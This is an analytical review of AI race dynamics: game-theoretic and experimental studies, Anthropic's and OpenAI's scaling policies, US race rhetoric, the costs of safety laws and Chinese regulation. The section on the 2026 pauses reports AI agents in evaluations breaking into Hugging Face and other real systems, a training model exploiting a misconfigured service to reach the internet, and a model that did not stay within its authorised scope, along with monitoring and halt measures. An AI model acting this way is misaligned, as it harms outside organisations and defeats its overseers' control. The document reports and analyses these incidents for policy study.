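Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the government safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about C, since a government can fund a safety institute and still care more about winning. Two of the preprint's authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

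*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion, arguing that fear of coming second can destroy the value of waiting. Standard investment theory says to delay an irreversible decision when a mistake would be very damaging, but in what the paper's subtitle calls the "suicide region", players deploy AI early however large the shared catastrophe would be.

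In Roussel and colleagues' formula, a state whose rival races gains 0.24 − 0.03C by racing too, where C is the harm from a catastrophe. A large enough C makes racing the worse choice, but only because a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning and so preventing the catastrophe. If pausing means certain defeat, the state faces the same 15% risk whatever it does, so C cancels out and racing is better by 0.43, even if the catastrophe is human extinction.

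The two papers therefore disagree partly about whether a state that slows down can still reduce the danger. It could if it won anyway, if it persuaded its rival to slow down, or if each additional racer adds its own risk. If none of these conditions held, the state would have no reason of its own to stop.

### Developers that can respond to each other

In the games so far, each player chooses once, but real developers can speed up or slow down in response to what they see. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

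Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm's speed of 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits. If it strikes at a constant rate λ, the main result follows from comparing growth rates. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race, and at g(α − β) if both pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their profit growth but exposes them to disaster at rate λ.

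| Disaster rate λ | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race; a lasting joint pace cannot hold |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both race, or both pace themselves |
| Above (1 − g)α | Both pace themselves; permanent racing cannot hold |

The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses its own growth while its rival's progress continues to hurt it. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the lower limit is 0.5 and the upper limit is 1. When the risk rises as capability moves further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert that risk into an equivalent constant rate.

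Between the two limits, both firms prefer pacing, but only if each expects the other to pace too. In an example with a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down briefly against a rival that always races earns slightly less (1.5%) than if it had raced throughout, so it is better off not slowing down alone.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down until the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. American officials who regard the lead itself as a source of security would see cooperating this way as a sacrifice. If capability is already too far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing.

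Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm's internal progress and the release that reveals it to rivals, during which a cheater can build a lead. At intermediate risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. In a version of the example with constant risk, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. A developer that keeps its best model private to prevent distillation also makes it harder for rivals to see whether it has slowed down.

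Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps firms hold back. The results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' older model choose once and can use information only to judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to notice cheating and respond.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

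A developer may rush because it wants money sooner, because other people would bear most of the damage from an accident, or because it wants to beat its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons by modeling three identical laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

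Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce danger before a laboratory will accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the period. Under a common rule for all three laboratories, a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for profits arriving a month later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 make up for the same delay in profits, 0.5 arise because the laboratory ignores the danger to the other two, and 7.5 arise because it fears losing the prize.

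| Case | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it creates, but speed still helps win the prize | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Ending the advantage that speed gives in winning the prize closes 91% of the gap if done first, but only 39% of the original gap if laboratories already count all the danger they create. The average of the two is 65%, which drops to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

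The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research and sets the prize's importance high enough to produce that result, so the prize's large role follows partly from this choice. The more reliable finding is that, in his model, impatience and disregard for others cannot explain such fast racing by themselves.

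In Gan's model too, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of laboratories racing, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-weight releases fall far short of this, because developers release models late and keep some research private. His calculation also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read whatever the laboratories published.

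### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific to play a race game. Their main analysis covers 338 of these people. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company, and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round.

Choosing Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5. Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

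A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The rules give these expected earnings to players who make the same choice in every round:

| Own choice, rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
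| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, such a player always does better with Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, the player does better with Unsafe only if the rival also chooses it, as in a trust dilemma.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either of their preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90% maximum risk, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose members apparently chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

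The other findings come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns by chance. The clearest is that players copied their opponents. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and the race was about level, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would now choose Unsafe by about 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe by 34%. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment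 is therefore better evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals than that falling behind causes it.

The game also differs from most of the models in that only the player who cut corners could suffer the setback. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the same kind of race, also limits the risk to that player. This suits a company whose faulty product ruins it, but the game does not test how people behave when their rival's accident could destroy them too.

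### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

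A model could play differently from people even when its average was close to theirs. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found people's games in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe in almost every round at low risk and almost never at high risk.

When the instructions described a model's imaginary executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a government used language models to simulate a rival state, its own description of that state could therefore determine much of the answer.

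The study also tested whether a model could follow the game. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. This small, old model was not among the seven players, so its errors are weak evidence about Claude Opus 5. But the seven did not take the same test, so it is unclear which of them understood the race well enough for their choices to count as strategy.

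Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these trials do not test the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

### From players to countries

Games like these are useful for checking arguments about states. Someone who says the United States must race because China will, for example, has to explain what racing achieves if the danger is shared, and why an American slowdown would not affect China's choice. Researchers cannot use them to predict what either government will do, because nobody has measured how much the leaders mind losing or how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues also note that a state is not a single player.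 An American president with four years in office may want quick results that do not serve the country in the long run.

Both countries also have several competing developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the team right behind it, and for an American laboratory that is usually another American laboratory. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese one is 0.5 behind with enmity of 1. If each rival decides separately whether to undercut the leader on safety, the American one limits the leader's safety to 0.4 and the Chinese one to 0.5. Doubling the lead over China would not make the leader safer, because the American rival sets the lower limit. Chip controls could make it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace, but a longer lead over China would not slow them by itself.

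Governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose that in Roussel and colleagues' game with equal sides, Washington believes C is 1 and Beijing believes it is 4. Washington races whatever Beijing does, so Beijing's best reply is to race as well. One government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race, even if the other was willing to pause.

The models also treat safety research differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions slow the team that takes them and don't help the others, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, safety knowledge protects everyone and the firms give up nothing to get it. Neither model includes a laboratory that pays for a safety method and then decides whether to share it with a rival.

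Models disagree on whether better safety research would slow a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes pacing, or keeping development to the speed of safety knowledge, easier because developers give up less growth by doing so. In their model with constant risk, raising g, the parameter for safety research, from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the disaster rate at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.1. Gan finds that laboratories respond by going faster, because each month of delay then prevents less harm. When he makes safety research 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%, but the laboratories speed up and bring it back to 66%. Safety research still helps in both models, which favours sharing it with Chinese developers as long as the shared methods do not also make their models more capable.

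## The rivalry's effect on American laboratories and policy

In theoretical models of AI competition, how careful a developer is depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies for training and releasing dangerous models both include a version of this dependence. Rivalry also affects safety through federal policy, because politicians and companies argue that binding rules would let China overtake the United States. Yet competition evidently leaves some room to stop, since Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026 after their agents attacked real systems.

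### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a stricter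 set that it recommends to the whole industry but cannot promise to follow alone.

An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
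| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that can fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the threshold to exclude models that merely keep progress from slowing down. The commitments to delay therefore apply to AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic's separate plans for models that could help someone make a biological weapon include keeping or improving its existing protections.

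The table does not cover the situation that most worries people who study races, in which a careless competitor is close behind. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay in that situation, or when it cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in the July text it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover. The decision in those cases now rests on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

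Anthropic writes only of "competitors" and does not name a country, but American and Chinese competitors would affect these commitments differently. American rivals are more likely to keep Anthropic from having a significant lead. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes the leading laboratories as changing places on the leaderboards every month, while Chinese models have trailed by about half a year. OpenAI or Google could end Anthropic's duty to delay even if there were no Chinese developers. A Chinese developer would matter more in the second row, where Anthropic is released from the duty to match everyone else if just one laboratory is close to a highly capable model and cannot show it is safe. Anthropic would also find it harder to get strong evidence about a laboratory in Beijing than about one in San Francisco.

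Anthropic was probably thinking of American competitors when it made the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. No Chinese company was then ahead of the leading American ones.

Competition was also only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

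- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate was hostile to regulation, and policymakers had come to put competitiveness and growth first.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

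China's progress is a large part of why Washington puts competitiveness first, and China is an obvious candidate for the kind of state that might steal a model. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry tie the necessary level of security to the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. By that reasoning, an agreement that also bound China could reduce the need for very expensive security.

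The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Competitors and the public could have said in advance when Anthropic would be breaking its old promise, which they can't do with the new policy.

### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

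OpenAI's safety policy has allowed for careless rivals since April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, models with High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement need safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If another developer releases or develops such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, and it accepts these conditions:

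- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk already created by other companies' models when it decides in ordinary reviews whether safeguards are sufficient, though this practice has drawn less notice.

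This is partly reasonable, because if anyone can download a model that helps with a certain cyberattack, a refusal by ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks. But when a rival has published its model's weights, users can remove the safeguards altogether, so even very light protections would satisfy the requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI would then be restrained mainly by its promise not to increase overall risk, and it assesses that risk itself.

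OpenAI's clause doesn't name a country either, but Chinese developers are the most likely to trigger it. They openly release more of their leading models, which trail closed American models in cyber skills by less than a year. If OpenAI relied on the clause each time an open model caught up, it might keep its strictest safeguards for a given capability only as long as it held the lead. In practice, its announcements in August and November 2026 described stricter requirements.

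OpenAI and Anthropic respond in opposite ways to uncertainty about their rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless. Anthropic must delay only if it can show that its rivals are far behind or careful, so it can continue when it is unsure. This difference matters most for Chinese developers, because both companies know least about their unreleased models. However, Anthropic's commitment covers pausing development, which is a much larger sacrifice than keeping a safeguard on a finished product.

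### The race argument in Washington

On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden executive order that required AI companies to report some safety information. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that held American companies back.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, made this reasoning official. It opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". It called for removing barriers to innovation, discouraging state regulation and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. Arbel and Tokson collect statements from officials who apply the same reasoning to safety. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated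 A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explicitly accepted a safety risk for the sake of speed when he ordered the use of AI in military systems, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend.

Members of Congress use the argument too. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Industry lobbyists made a similar argument for a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has warned that falling behind China in AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

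Many people who cite competition with China to argue against AI regulation would oppose it anyway, so it is hard to say how many votes the argument changes. It did not stop California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

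The argument can also discourage caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a Shanghai conference when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### How companies promoted it, and why some believe it

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China's State Council set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would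 leave American companies behind Chinese ones. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, and had courted the Chinese government two years earlier.

Defence contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to urge the Pentagon to buy more AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in those years. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

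After ChatGPT's release, companies increasingly used competition with China as an argument against safety laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models before release. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. Its president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz then launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who favour the industry. The fund opposed policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

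Transformer's history is better evidence of what companies said than of why they said it. It draws on a paper that treats the race story as exaggerated and dangerous. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and supported research groups that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

Some executives clearly believe there is a race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In 2024 he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly, limit their rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries the benefits in return for moving towards democracy. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published the same year, that the survival of the free world was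 at stake. Someone who holds that view can sincerely worry that AI is dangerous and still want America to build it first. Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund based on his analysis, which reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, so his beliefs are hard to separate from his self-interest.

American companies use the argument that the United States is in a race with China to support different policies. Anthropic concludes that Washington should restrict chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, concludes that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". OpenAI uses the argument to seek data centres and training data. Each company's conclusion helps its own business, which is a good reason to distrust the argument as a guide to regulation. Whether safety rules would make the United States lose its lead is an empirical question.

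### What safety laws would cost

Scott Alexander is one of the few people to quantify the claim, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looks at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They call for the largest companies to publish their safety policies and their rules for model behaviour, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

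Testing is the part that costs money. Alexander guesses that two nonprofit testers, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for similar work at a large company. He estimates that training a model such as GPT-6 costs $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.03% to 0.1% to the cost.

People at AI laboratories told Alexander that money for tests was the smaller part of the burden, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs once they counted staff, complexity and delay. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which campaigners might ask for next. He assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, so a 2% increase in costs would cut that advantage to about 9.8 times.

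Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which makes it possible to express these costs in time. If each equal multiplication of compute buys an equal amount of time, a ratio of r is worth log₁₀(r) times the full lead. That gives the following losses:

| Change | Compute advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Costs rise 2% (Alexander's estimate) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
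| Costs rise 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Costs rise 20% | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | about 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Alexander cites. He points out that Sacks has opposed safety regulation because of China while working to loosen chip controls, which would shrink the American advantage far more than safety regulation would. Independent testers find that the American lead is closer to six months than to two years. If ten times the compute gives a lead of only six months, every loss in the table shrinks in proportion, and chip sales still matter much more than safety laws.

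Several of Alexander's inputs are guesses, and he sympathises with the safety movement, but he would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the current laws to threaten America's lead. However, he thinks rules such as Colorado's, which require schools, hospitals and businesses to assess AI decisions for discrimination, could slow adoption, where he expects China to compete hardest. He adds that safety laws might help America, since SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and a small law now might prevent one passed in panic after an accident.

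Delay is a stronger objection to testing than expense, because a laboratory can pay for more testers but cannot recover lost time. A four-week test uses up about 15% of a six-month lead if nothing else can proceed in the meantime, but much of the work can overlap. A company can train its next model while it waits to release the current one, so a delayed release reduces revenue before it slows progress in capability.

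Alexander's estimate covers the cost of testing a model but not the cost of responding if it fails. The laws he considers mostly require companies to look for dangers and report them. Acting on a serious danger could cost far more, and OpenAI had to act on one in the summer of 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed that work case by case. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical cyber capability.

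According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra experiments stayed paused until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it began a limited release, AFP reported.

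After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next stop was more abrupt, and followed an incident on 20 September in which a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account. It has since built a control room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within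 its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI accepted that its new safeguards slow its releases.

These measures cost much more than the laws Alexander considered. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference it monitors. Total costs must rise by less, because that inference is only part of OpenAI's compute, but even a 5% increase would be more than twice what Alexander allows for all the laws together.

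The effect on the lead was still modest. The two pauses with published lengths total 25 days. If all progress at the frontier had depended on OpenAI, and it had made none on those days, the frontier would have lost about one point on Epoch's capabilities index. The best open models had trailed it by about eight points earlier in the year. The actual loss from the pauses was probably smaller, because OpenAI continued other work and not all of its American rivals stopped.

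OpenAI slowed down just as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were bringing Chinese developers unusually close to American ones on public tests, so it is hard to argue that Chinese competition makes any pause impossible. OpenAI's August statement does not mention China or any other competitor, either as a reason to hurry or as a limit on how long it could wait.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that companies would stop to prevent a danger that had not yet appeared. Both companies paused after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Such break-ins expose a company to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop. It has weaker selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. The pauses also lasted days or weeks, so they cannot show what OpenAI would do if a safety problem took a year to solve and a competitor was three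 months behind.

### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported a coordinated slowdown, and that more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement endorsing one. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned that week with a widely read warning about AI growing out of control.

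Amodei's plan, as summarised by the news agency ANI, has three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Only the last step involves China. An agreement among American companies could remove much of the competitive pressure without Beijing's participation, but it could not last indefinitely, because a slowdown longer than the American lead would let Chinese developers catch up.

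The executives endorsed a "coordinated" slowdown, and Semafor reported that Amodei and Hassabis had both suggested earlier in the year that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. An executive who endorses a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the others agree and someone can check that they comply. The commitment to have evaluators inside the laboratories is more informative than the endorsements because those evaluators would help check compliance.

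Trump rejected the idea the next day. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). He accepted that some regulation might be necessary but gave no details, and argued that winning would help with the risks (AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). On 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not working with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

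Trump's argument is hard to reconcile with the one his administration made in January 2025, when Sacks took DeepSeek's success as proof that the race was too close for safety rules. By September 2026, Trump was saying that the United States led "by a lot" and therefore should not slow down. If a small lead and a large one are both reasons not to regulate, the size of the lead does not determine whether to regulate. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, a developer is best able to wait when it has a large lead.

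The administration did accept voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AP described as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it cannot be enforced in court. Auditors could make it harder for a company to hide a serious incident, which would help competitors decide whether to trust it. But these provisions do not set the common pace that the executives had said they wanted two weeks earlier.

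Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Because Washington is unwilling to set the pace of AI development at home or accept a pace set abroad, American companies that want to slow down would have to agree to do so among themselves.

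## Safety practice and regulation in China

A Chinese company must satisfy a regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public, which no American federal law requires. Yet American opponents of AI regulation often argue that any new rule would slow only the United States, as if Chinese developers faced no comparable restrictions. Their argument is closer to the truth for dangers such as agents that escape human control, because China relies mostly on guidance for these and its developers publish far less about their precautions than the leading American laboratories do.

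### Before and after launch

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. The central regulations are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which have been in force since August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must assess the security of any service that could sway public opinion and register it with the Cyberspace Administration.

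A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment:

1. The company checks samples of its training data and drops sources that contain too much illegal material.
2. It puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It checks that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer.

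The standard lists 31 risks, which include incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets.

After launch, a company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material, visibly and with hidden data in the file. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft of the rules would have required these services to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide. As 15 July approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents.

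Rules for other agents are at an earlier stage. Under government guidance from May 2026, agents should stay within authorised limits and systems should block abnormal behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. In sensitive fields, agents could face extra tests and product recalls.

Sheehan thinks China has regulated AI without dramatically slowing innovation. This is some evidence against the claim in Washington that any regulation would make the United States lose the race. The evidence is limited because testing a chatbot's answers is much less burdensome than pausing a training run, which China has not required its laboratories to do.

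### Where the rules are thin

| Risk | Main Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Banned or destabilising content | Tests and registration before launch | Binding |
| Deceptive AI-generated media | Labels | Binding |
| Harm from companion chatbots | Rules of July 2026 | Binding |
| Agents that exceed their authority | Guidance of May 2026 | Mostly advisory |
| Loss of control, deception of testers | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Advisory |
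| Help with biological weapons | A general warning in the 2024 standard | No specific test |

China's binding rules mostly govern the content that AI services provide to the public. Sheehan traces this emphasis to the earliest regulations, which Beijing wrote to keep AI from disrupting its existing controls on information.

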